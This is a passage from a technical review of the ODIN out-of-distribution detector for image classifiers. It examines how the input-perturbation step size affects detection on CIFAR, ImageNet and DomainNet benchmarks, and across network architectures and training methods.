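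### Stand-ins for the missing OOD data

Another option is to make OOD data from the training set. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* describes a procedure that removes some classes at random, trains a new network on the rest, and treats the removed classes as OOD. It repeats this with different classes, finds the detector settings that work best on average, and applies them to the original network. Unlike the ID-only rule, this procedure evaluates settings on both ID data and the held-out classes, so it could select ε = 0 if that works best.

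The experiments cover five newer detectors but not ODIN. For detectors with one adjustable parameter, tuning on the held-out classes worked about as well as tuning on real OOD data. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, ReAct had an AUROC of 87.5% when tuned on the held-out classes and 87.1% when tuned on Tiny ImageNet. A detector with seven parameters did worse with the held-out classes, dropping from 89.7% to 86.8%. ODIN with a fixed temperature has only ε to tune, so held-out classes may work for it too.

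Tuning the step on a network trained without some of the classes can give the wrong value. When Liang and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, the best step for a 28-layer Wide ResNet fell to about a thirteenth of its usual value, so a step tuned on that network would have been far too short for one trained on all 100 classes. The procedure also needs many extra networks (50 for CIFAR-10), which removes ODIN's advantage of working on an already trained classifier.

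Random noise is easier to obtain than real out-of-distribution data for tuning, but it can be a poor substitute. VRA, a detector with three parameters, had an AUROC of 71.8% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when tuned on noise, compared with 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. Tuning ReAct on noise instead of held-out classes lowered its AUROC by less than a point.

### How sensitive is the result to ε?

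Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, 2022) describe ODIN's performance as very sensitive to ε. They tested several ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from 200 classes outside ImageNet's thousand. They tried five step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005 at temperatures of 100 and 1000, with ε = 0 at T = 1000 as the control.

The best setting depended on the measure. Across all the networks, the highest AUROC, 82.2%, came from a ResNet-152 with ε = 0.0024 and T = 100. The lowest FPR95, 76.9%, came from a ResNeXt-101 with no step and T = 1000. FPR95 here counts OOD images as positive, so it is the share of ID images wrongly flagged. Someone tuning for AUROC could therefore choose a step where someone tuning for FPR95 would choose none. Because the two results come from different networks, they don't show how changing ε affects a single detector.

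Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, published a cleaner sweep, but they measured how the ODIN score relates to score instability, not how accurately it detects OOD images. Many detectors depend on a reference set of ID images, so their scores would change slightly with a different sample. Lee and Kang resample the reference set 200 times, recompute a distance-based score for each test image, and call the standard deviation of that score the image's verdict instability. They then measure the rank correlation between this instability and the ODIN score, counting higher ODIN scores as more OOD-like. A correlation of 0 means the two orderings are unrelated.

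| ε, normalised units | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.273 | −0.221 |
| 0.0005 | −0.227 | −0.159 |
| 0.001 | −0.194 | −0.115 |
| 0.0014 | −0.179 | −0.087 |
| 0.002 | −0.165 | −0.055 |
| 0.004 | −0.142 | +0.002 |

With no step, the images that ODIN scores as most likely to be out-of-distribution tend to have more stable decisions. The step weakens this relationship, and on ImageNet the largest step removes it. Because steps are measured in normalised units, even the largest changes raw pixel values by only about 0.001. Very small steps can therefore noticeably change how ODIN ranks images.

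The correlation doesn't measure whether the new order is better for detection, because Lee and Kang remove the differences between ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images before computing it, and detection depends on those differences. Detection could be better or worse when the correlation is near zero.

Their main experiments use ε = 0.0014, which they call the published value. They leave it untuned because tuning would require labelled OOD data. In raw units, their step is only about a quarter the size of the one Liang and colleagues used, although both are given as 0.0014. Judging by the original results for the 28-layer Wide ResNet, a step that is too small may hurt detection less than one that is too large.

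### What benchmarks and libraries use

The instructions for the original ODIN code, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, list a separate ε for each network and OOD set, with values from 0 to 0.0048, and advise users to tune ε for their own model. Later software mostly sets ε in a simpler way.

OpenOOD tries only two step sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028, and keeps the one with the higher AUROC on validation OOD data, according to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026). The validation images come from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet classifiers. Both datasets also supply test images, so the tuning data resemble part of the test data more closely than one could expect in deployment. Because neither step size is 0, the search can't turn the perturbation off, even when perturbing the inputs lowers AUROC on the validation images.

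The two-value list can also be too short. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* extends it to seven values, up to 0.0098, for classifiers that may rely on misleading cues, such as the water behind a waterbird. OpenOOD's automatic search is optional and, according to its instructions, off by default, so two people can run ODIN from the same benchmark code with different step sizes.

Some libraries, including detectors, leave the perturbation out unless the user asks for it. For detectors, the suggested search covers step sizes up to 0.005 in increments of 0.0001. MathWorks lists a temperature and a threshold but no step size for MATLAB's "odin" method, so the method appears to use temperature scaling alone.

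pytorch-ood goes the other way. On normalised CIFAR images, its default of 0.05 is about three times the largest step in ODIN's original search. The library's own CIFAR-10 example, titled *ODIN*, doesn't use this default. It sets ε to 0.002 and supplies the standard deviations, which puts the step in raw units.

That example is also a useful test of the perturbation. The temperature has no effect in this code, so comparing its ODIN with MSP amounts to comparing ε = 0.002 with ε = 0 at T = 1. For a Wide ResNet, the step raised AUROC on all six OOD sets:

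| OOD set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| LSUN (crop) | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| LSUN (resize) | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| Uniform noise | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.3% | 97.7% |

The gain on LSUN (crop) is surprising because every step size tried at T = 1000 made detection worse on that dataset for the original CIFAR-10 networks. Temperature could explain the difference, but this network was also trained differently, and the library's step follows only the predicted class's logit. Still, an ε that hurts in one version of ODIN can help in another on the same OOD images.

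## On which data sets does it help, and on which does it hurt?

Most of the results so far use the OOD sets that Liang and colleagues chose in 2017. On the newer OpenOOD benchmark, ODIN does worse than MSP on near-OOD images for all four training sets, and better on far-OOD images for three of the four. There is fairly good evidence that the perturbation itself hurts on near-OOD data, but little that it helps on far-OOD data, where the temperature can account for nearly all of ODIN's gain.

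### The OpenOOD results

Zhang and colleagues used four training sets in OpenOOD v1.5: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes). They trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used one pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

For the CIFAR networks, the near-OOD data are the other CIFAR set and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD data are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenery). Both ImageNet benchmarks use SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-selected images) as near-OOD data, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD data.

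Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. They also excluded the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN sets used in the original ODIN experiments, because resizing left obvious artifacts that make the images trivial to detect. The perturbation had shown some of its most convincing gains on those resized sets.

OpenOOD tunes detectors on validation images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test data. For ODIN, the search covers step sizes of 0.0014 and 0.0028 but not 0, so every ODIN result below includes a perturbation. The table gives AUROC in percent:

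| Training data | OOD group | MSP | Calibrated softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
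| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

The scores in the three middle columns need no perturbation. "Calibrated softmax" is the softmax score at the mild temperature used for calibration. The maximum logit is the predicted class's logit before softmax.

### How good are the stand-ins for a temperature-only control?

OpenOOD has no row for ODIN with ε = 0, but the maximum logit comes close. At T = 1000, ODIN without a step ranks images almost exactly by U₁, the mean gap between the top logit and the others. If f̄ is the mean of all N logits, then

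U₁ = N/(N − 1) × (f_ŷ − f̄)

where f_ŷ is the top logit. So the two scores give the same ranking if f̄ is the same for every image. If it isn't, they can disagree. An image with logits 10, 9 and 2 has a higher maximum logit than one with logits 8, 0 and −2, but its mean gap is 4.5 and the other image's is 9.

The mean logit f̄ probably varies very little in these networks. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to class i's last-layer weights is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability, yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and h is the list of features. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the yᵢ, so these gradients cancel when summed over the classes and never change the average of the class weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, does shrink that average. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used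 for CIFAR, the average should fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, assuming weight decay applies to the last layer as usual. This would make f̄ nearly constant.

The energy score is a slightly rougher control because at T = 1 it exceeds the top logit by between 0 and log N, and by more when the prediction is uncertain.

The published table doesn't list the temperature used for each ODIN result. A temperature below 1000 would give a ranking somewhere between those of MSP and the maximum logit, so it's safest to compare ODIN with all four of the other columns.

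On near-OOD data, ODIN scores below all four for every training set, trailing the lowest of them by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100, 2.2 on ImageNet-200 and 1.1 on ImageNet-1K. No choice of temperature seems likely to explain this, so the perturbation is probably the cause. The CIFAR-10 gap is also well beyond the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of 1.9 points for ODIN and 0.5 for the maximum logit.

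The maximum logit, a control that needs only one forward pass, matches or exceeds most of ODIN's far-OOD gains over MSP. On ImageNet-1K, ODIN beats MSP by 4.2 points and the maximum logit beats MSP by 4.3. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 1.5 and 1.9 points. ODIN beats every other method in the table only on ImageNet-200, where it leads the maximum logit by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, it trails all of them by at least 2.8 points.

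### CIFAR, one OOD set at a time

Averages hide large differences between the far-OOD sets. Chen and colleagues published separate results for each OOD set in 2025, using the OpenOOD protocol. For CIFAR-10, their table includes the energy score as a control. For CIFAR-100, the nearest equivalent is the calibrated softmax. All values are AUROC in percent:

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, ODIN | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, calibrated | CIFAR-100, ODIN |
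|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR set (near) | 87.2 | 86.4 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 88.9 | 88.8 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| MNIST (far) | 92.6 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 83.8 |
| SVHN (far) | 91.5 | 91.8 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| Textures (far) | 89.9 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Places365 (far) | 88.9 | 89.3 | 85.1 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 |

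With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, ODIN beats MSP only on MNIST, and the energy score also achieves about two-thirds of that gain. On SVHN, another far-OOD set of digits, ODIN is 7 points below the energy score, a larger deficit than on either near-OOD set.

For CIFAR-100, ODIN's average far-OOD gain depends heavily on MNIST. ODIN raises AUROC by 7.7 points on MNIST, 2.0 on Textures and 0.2 on Places365, and lowers it by 3.9 on SVHN. Without MNIST, the average would fall by about half a point instead of rising by 1.5.

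On CIFAR-10, ODIN does worse by FPR95, which in OpenOOD is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD, than by AUROC. The average FPR95 over the six sets rises from 37.2% with MSP to 63.8% with ODIN. With the energy score, it is 48.2%, so roughly 11 of the 27 points come from switching to a logit-based score and 16 from the perturbation. Even on MNIST, where ODIN improves AUROC, FPR95 barely changes, from 23.6% with MSP to 23.8% with ODIN.

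On CIFAR-100, ODIN changes FPR95 much less, from 54.8% to 57.9% on near-OOD data and from 58.7% to 58.9% on far-OOD data. So by this measure ODIN doesn't help on far-OOD data, even with the effect of temperature included.

### New classes or new styles?

The OOD sets above differ from the training data in both subject and style, so it is hard to tell which difference the method responds to. Hsu and colleagues separated the two with DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of the first 173 classes ("real-A"). Photographs of the remaining classes ("real-B") differ from the training data only in subject (a semantic shift), while drawings of the first 173 classes differ only in style (a non-semantic shift).

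ODIN here uses T = 1000 and a step size chosen from ID images alone. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted:

| OOD images | New classes? | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | yes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Sketches | no | 75.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 68.8% |
| Sketches | yes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 63.2% |
| Infographics | no | 79.6% | 82.7% | 76.5% | 72.2% |
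| Infographics | yes | 82.1% | 85.3% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| Quick drawings | no | 78.8% | 96.4% | 78.9% | 20.1% |
| Quick drawings | yes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 77.9% | 16.4% |
| Uniform noise | yes | 54.7% | 75.6% | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| Gaussian noise | yes | 71.3% | 95.5% | 99.4% | 53.1% |

ODIN has a lower AUROC than MSP only in the row where the classes are new but the style is the same. It gains most on noise and quick drawings, which look least like photographs.

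Once the drawing style has changed, adding new classes makes little difference to ODIN. Its AUROC is 96.4% for quick drawings of known classes and 96.9% for quick drawings of new ones. This suggests that ODIN responds mainly to the drawing style and much less to what the drawing shows. If a classifier is supposed to recognise a quickly drawn dog as a dog, ODIN would then raise many more false alarms than MSP.

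Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID. When they include them in their "full-spectrum" tests, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1K falls by more than 10 points. By that standard, the increase from 78.8% to 96.4% on quick drawings of known classes is a failure, because the detector should treat those drawings as ID.

The DomainNet test has no temperature-only control, so we can't tell how much the perturbation contributed. On OpenOOD's near-OOD data, switching from MSP to the maximum logit changed AUROC by less than a point in either direction. The 5.2-point loss on new photographs is therefore more likely to come from the perturbation than from temperature. The large gains on drawings are harder to attribute, because temperature alone also produced large gains on several photo sets in the original experiments.

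### Fourteen wins out of sixteen

Tajwar and colleagues tested ODIN with temperature scaling (T = 1000) but no perturbation (ε = 0), so their results don't show whether perturbation helps, even though they seem to contradict OpenOOD. They compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD data without tuning on OOD images, and ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of them. They set ε to 0 because they saw no principled way to choose it without OOD data, and they warned that an untuned step could make ODIN worse than MSP.

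This removes most of the conflict. In the OpenOOD table, the maximum logit beats MSP in six of the eight comparisons, and ODIN beats MSP in three. In both studies, temperature scaling usually helps a little, and the detector with the perturbation often does worse. Such results are easy to misread because the name ODIN is used for the detector both with and without the perturbation.

The 14 wins are also small. Twelve are under one point of AUROC, and the largest is 2.0 points. In one of the two losses, temperature scaling lowered AUROC by 6.7 points, from 74.3% to 67.6%, for a CIFAR-10 network and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

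In a second experiment, Tajwar and colleagues tuned T and ε on the OOD data, with 0 among the possible step sizes. Here are the results for the two CIFAR training sets, using a ResNet-34:

| Training data | OOD set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, T = 1000, ε = 0 | AUROC, tuned ODIN | Best T | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 10 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 10 | 0 |
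| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3% | 67.6% | 72.5% | 1 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 90.0% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 1 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (resize) | 93.2% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 1 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 1000 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 81.2% | 96.2% | 10 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 1000 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 81.2% | 83.1% | 90.1% | 10 | 0.005 |
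| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (resize) | 82.7% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 10 | 0.005 |

Tuning selected a step of 0, though nonzero steps were available, for both pairings of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and for the CIFAR-100 network on STL-10. STL-10 has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10 and similar photographs. These three pairs have the closest OOD data, so they support the near-OOD half of the rule.

The perturbation did much better on three other pairs, all with the CIFAR-100 network. Tuning raised AUROC by 15 points on SVHN and by about 7 on each of the resized photo sets. The tuned temperature also differed from 1000, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because MSP and the control are within 2 points of each other on all three pairs.

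The remaining six pairs used SVHN as the training set and left little room for improvement, because MSP already had an AUROC of about 95% or more on each. The best step sizes were all above 0, but tuning raised the control's AUROC by at most half a point.

Tuned ODIN does worse than MSP on two pairs, by 1.8 points for CelebA and by 0.9 points for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. This is puzzling because the search included T = 1 with ε = 0, which is the same detector as MSP, so tuned ODIN should never do worse. The listed settings also come from one run, while the AUROCs are averages over three. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, but the 15-point gain is much too large to dismiss this way.

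Tajwar and colleagues repeated their experiments with networks trained on a tenth of the data, and the contrast was even sharper. For CIFAR-10 networks, tuning raised AUROC on SVHN from 55.5% to 93.5%, but on CIFAR-100 only from 79.0% to 79.1%. The best step on SVHN was 0.05 for the small training set and 0 for the full one. So the best step for the same OOD images can be large or zero depending on the amount of training data, even with the same classes and type of network.

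### What the ImageNet results show

On ImageNet-1K, ODIN's AUROC for far-OOD data was almost the same as the maximum logit's. The FPR95 results from Chen and colleagues are less favourable:

| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Calibrated softmax | 64.5% | 46.6% |
| Maximum logit | 67.8% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 68.6% | 38.4% |
| ODIN | 72.5% | 44.0% |

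On far-OOD data, ODIN does better than MSP but wrongly flags about 6 percentage points more of the ID images than the maximum logit does. On near-OOD data, it does worse than every other method in the table. If the maximum logit is a fair control, the perturbation worsens FPR95 on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

Chen and colleagues tested four ImageNet models that differ in how they were trained, and ODIN had a lower far-OOD AUROC than MSP on only one of them. On the standard ResNet-50, ODIN raised AUROC from 85.2% to 89.5% and lowered FPR95 from 51.5% to 44.0%. These figures contradict their written claim that ODIN reduces far-OOD performance compared with MSP on all the ImageNet models.

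OpenOOD's choice of ε may also favour far-OOD data on ImageNet. The validation images there come from the same source as one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning keeps whichever of 0.0014 and 0.0028 works better on far-OOD images, regardless of its effect on near-OOD ones. For the CIFAR networks, OpenOOD chooses between the same two step sizes using near-OOD validation images, but ODIN still did worse than MSP on near-OOD data.

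To isolate the effect of the step on ImageNet, a test would need to compare several step sizes with no step, using the same network and temperature throughout. Srivastava and colleagues' ImageNet-O results don't do this, because their best results with and without a step came from different networks. Zhang and colleagues also consider ImageNet-O biased, because its makers selected images that fool a ResNet-50 with MSP. That selection puts MSP at a disadvantage and could make any detector that ranks images differently look better than it is.

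Lee and Kang's 2026 sweep kept the network fixed but didn't measure detection accuracy. The comparison with the maximum logit is the best available evidence on the perturbation at this scale, and it suggests little or no benefit.

### How well does the near and far rule hold?

Three kinds of experiment support the near-OOD half of the rule. ODIN does worse than every rough temperature-only control on all four OpenOOD training sets, and worse than MSP on new classes of photographs in DomainNet. In the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, tuning resulted in no perturbation step for the closest pairs of data sets.

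A standard step usually seems to hurt detection when the unfamiliar classes are closely related to the training classes, but a small, well-chosen step can help a little. In the original experiments, the perturbation alone lowered a Wide ResNet's FPR95 by 4 points on 20 CIFAR-100 classes left out of training. However, Liang and colleagues had tuned the step on those same classes, which OpenOOD doesn't allow.

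Tiny ImageNet, which OpenOOD counts as near-OOD for CIFAR networks, is a more revealing exception. ODIN does worse than MSP on it for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the perturbation helped on the resized version with artifacts, both in the original experiments and for the CIFAR-100 network of Tajwar and colleagues. These studies also differ in their networks and step sizes. Since the subjects of the photographs are much the same, though, the artifacts are a plausible reason for the difference, and they may explain a good deal of the perturbation's early success.

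The rule fails more often on far-OOD data. For CIFAR-10 networks, ODIN does worse than both MSP and the energy score on SVHN, Textures and Places365, and the perturbation raised FPR95 on LSUN (crop) in the original experiments. On ImageNet-1K, the apparent far-OOD gain is no larger than the gain from using the maximum logit.

A better guide may be whether the OOD images look like ordinary photographs at the pixel level. For CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbation tends to help with random noise, MNIST's white digits on black, and photographs with resizing artifacts. It tends to hurt with clean photographs of house numbers, textures, scenery or other objects. The DomainNet results fit this too, with a loss on photographs and the biggest gains on noise and quick drawings.

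This pattern was found after the fact, and it has exceptions. The perturbation slightly improved FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet (crop), which consists of ordinary photograph patches, for both CIFAR-10 networks that had a temperature-only control. CIFAR-100 networks fit the pattern less well. Their best steps on LSUN (crop) were large, and a step of 0.01 gave the 15-point gain on SVHN, even though the smaller steps in OpenOOD coincided with a loss on that data set.

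Comparing MNIST with SVHN would be a good test of the original explanation. If perturbation raises the scores of ID images more because their gradients are larger, a CIFAR-10 network should have small gradients on MNIST and large ones on SVHN, at least among images with similar scores. Measuring this would take one backward pass per image on publicly available networks.

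## How much depends on the network and its training?

Liang and colleagues described ODIN as compatible with diverse network architectures, and it beat MSP on the DenseNets and Wide ResNets they tried. Later results vary much more. For CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on house numbers (SVHN), ODIN raised AUROC by 1.5 points on a DenseNet and lowered it by 23.8 points on a ResNet. Training sometimes matters more than architecture. Very few of these experiments separate the effect of the perturbation from that of temperature scaling, so the reasons for these differences are unclear.

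### DenseNet and ResNet-34

Hsu and colleagues ran their ID-only version of ODIN (T = 1000) on both a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet. Each cell gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three training runs, first for MSP and then for ODIN:

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 92.1 → 88.2 | 90.0 → 81.2 | 79.0 → 90.5 | 78.9 → 84.8 |
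| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 91.5 → 90.1 | 87.3 → 81.1 | 76.4 → 91.1 | 75.1 → 85.7 |
| LSUN (crop) | 93.0 → 91.3 | 92.0 → 77.9 | 78.6 → 89.9 | 78.8 → 80.3 |
| LSUN (resize) | 93.9 → 92.9 | 91.6 → 88.5 | 78.2 → 93.0 | 76.2 → 86.6 |
| iSUN | 93.0 → 92.2 | 90.1 → 86.1 | 76.8 → 91.6 | 75.2 → 85.9 |
| SVHN | 88.1 → 89.6 | 87.7 → 63.9 | 78.1 → 85.6 | 75.1 → 80.2 |
| Average change | −1.2 | −10.0 | +12.4 | +7.4 |

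ODIN does better on the DenseNet than on the ResNet with both training sets, by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. But the training data make a bigger difference than the network. Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 improves ODIN's average effect by 14 points for the DenseNet and 17 for the ResNet, probably partly because MSP leaves more room for improvement on CIFAR-100.

The 23.8-point loss on SVHN is too large to be chance, since the standard deviation over the three runs was 2.4 points for MSP and 4.3 for ODIN. The DenseNet's gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance, because MSP's standard deviation there was 4.8. The ResNet's gain on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100, from 75.1% to 80.2%, is about twice the standard deviation of either detector.

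Retraining the same network on the same data can also change the result completely. Across three CIFAR-100 DenseNets, ODIN's FPR95 on Gaussian noise averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 47 points. This would happen if the detector caught all the noise with one network and none with the other two.

ODIN sometimes improves FPR95 while lowering AUROC. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with LSUN (resize) as the OOD set, FPR95 improved from 42.5% to 31.9%, but AUROC fell from 91.6% to 88.5%. The same happened on iSUN and Tiny ImageNet (resize). ODIN rejected more OOD images at the 95% threshold, but the ones it still accepted outscored more ID images than before. On SVHN both measures got worse, with FPR95 rising from 55.5% to 70.3%.

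Architecture doesn't explain all of this. Hsu and colleagues trained the DenseNets for 300 passes through the data and the ResNets for 200, with different batch sizes and weight decay. They also set ε separately for each network, without listing the values, and comparing ODIN with MSP changes both T and ε. The DeConf scores do have a comparison with ε = 0, and there the step lowered the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34s' results on SVHN by at most 1.5 points. So perturbation doesn't always hurt a ResNet-34 badly, and the damage must also depend on the score, the step size or the temperature.

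### Networks that withstand image corruption

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested ODIN on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers that stay accurate on altered images. They often call these networks adversarially trained, which would mean the training data included images altered by attacks like the fast gradient sign method. But they also write that they mainly took the top models for general corruptions, such as noise and blur. Their LRR network comes from research on compressing networks by removing weights, and AugMix trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image. Neither is a defence against attacks, so these results shouldn't count as evidence about adversarial training.

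The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over OpenOOD's six OOD sets, with the energy score as a rough temperature-only control:

| CIFAR-10 network | MSP | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| LRR | 91.6% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 92.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

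On LRR, ODIN's AUROC is 12.9 points below MSP's, and its FPR95 (here the share of ID images wrongly flagged) is 68.7%, compared with 32.9% for MSP. The energy score stays within 0.3 points of MSP, so the perturbation probably causes nearly all of the loss. The two "Decks" are ensembles of several networks. Chen and colleagues note that most detectors perform about as well as MSP on them, so the lack of harm from ODIN isn't very informative.

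For CIFAR-100, LRR-CARD-Deck is the apparent success. ODIN raised its far-OOD AUROC from 78.6% to 81.2%, although near-OOD AUROC fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Nearly all of the far-OOD gain comes from MNIST, and the networks that aren't ensembles show the same thing in a more extreme form:

| CIFAR-100 network | MNIST, MSP → ODIN | SVHN, MSP → ODIN | All six sets, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 76.1 → 83.8 | 78.4 → 74.5 | 78.6 → 79.5 |
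| LRR | 74.7 → 95.0 | 78.9 → 66.3 | 77.8 → 77.7 |
| Binary | 67.0 → 91.1 | 81.0 → 64.4 | 76.4 → 76.9 |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 80.6 → 95.7 | 78.5 → 66.7 | 78.9 → 77.9 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 70.3 → 80.1 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 79.5 → 80.6 |

Average AUROC hardly changes, even though AUROC on a single OOD set changes by up to 24 points. Mild temperature scaling raises AUROC on MNIST by at most 3.3 points for any of these networks, so it can't account for the large gains. Whatever makes the perturbation help on MNIST and hurt on SVHN seems stronger in the single robust networks than in the standard one. However, only one copy of each robust network is available, so it is unknown how much the results vary between training runs.

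The ImageNet results come closer to isolating the effect of training, because they use the same ResNet-50 architecture and vary how the training images are altered or mixed. On far-OOD data, ODIN's AUROC was within 0.2 points of the energy score's for standard training, for AugMix and for RegMixup, which blends pairs of images. For PixMix, which mixes photographs with fractals and similar patterns, ODIN's AUROC was 84.5%, compared with 89.3% for the energy score. If the energy score is a fair control, changing the training images was enough to make the perturbation hurt detection.

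### Training against attacks

The best available evidence on real adversarial training comes from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). Its method, ALOE, builds on outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give all classes nearly equal probability on a large set of unrelated images. ALOE does the same but first attacks every training image, both ID and outlier, changing each pixel value by up to 1/255.

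Adversarial training should leave the perturbation less to work with. A network trained this way learns to keep its output steady when pixel values change by up to 1/255, or about 0.0039. The ODIN step in the CIFAR-100 experiments was 0.0028 in raw pixel units, so it stays within that range. These are the results for DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD sets without any attack on the test images:

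| Training | FPR95, MSP → ODIN | AUROC, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 → 58.8 | 71.9 → 83.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 56.5 → 47.6 | 87.7 → 90.1 |
| ALOE | 62.0 → 58.5 | 83.7 → 85.8 |

ODIN lowers FPR95 by 8.9 points after outlier exposure but only 3.5 after ALOE, even though ALOE leaves more errors to remove. That fits the expectation, but the temperature changed as well. On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, with a reduction of 0.3 points after outlier exposure and 1.0 after ALOE, although FPR95 was already about 5%, which left little to gain.

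The same experiments include a network trained against attacks but not on outliers. This would be the most direct test, but the published results for it cover only MSP, which had an FPR95 of 67.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.7% for ordinary training.

### A loss designed for ODIN

If ODIN works because ID images have large gradients, one could train a network to have larger ones. Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, propose the Gradient Quotient loss for this purpose:

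L = −log S_y + λ ‖∇ₓS_y‖₁ / Σ_{j≠y} ‖∇ₓS_j‖₁

The first term is the ordinary training loss for the true class y. The second, weighted by λ, is the gradient norm of the true class's probability divided by the sum of the norms for the other classes. Jevnisek and Avidan write that they want the true class's gradient to be larger than the others. But training minimizes L, and the formula as printed gives a lower L when the true class's gradient is smaller, which is the opposite of their stated aim.

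There is a second difficulty. Class probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero:

∇ₓS_y = −Σ_{j≠y} ∇ₓS_j

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the quotient can never exceed 1. With two classes it always equals 1, so the extra term does nothing. Jevnisek and Avidan set λ to 10⁻⁶, so the term adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the loss. Training depends on how the term changes with the weights, not on its size, so it could still have an effect, though a large one would be surprising.

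They nevertheless report that ID gradients became larger. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the norms of ∇ₓ log S spread to much higher values on ID images, while those on all but one of the OOD sets hardly grew. This is what the perturbation needs, but the detection results are mixed. Each cell gives ODIN's result with ordinary training and then with the new loss, averaged over ten OOD sets:

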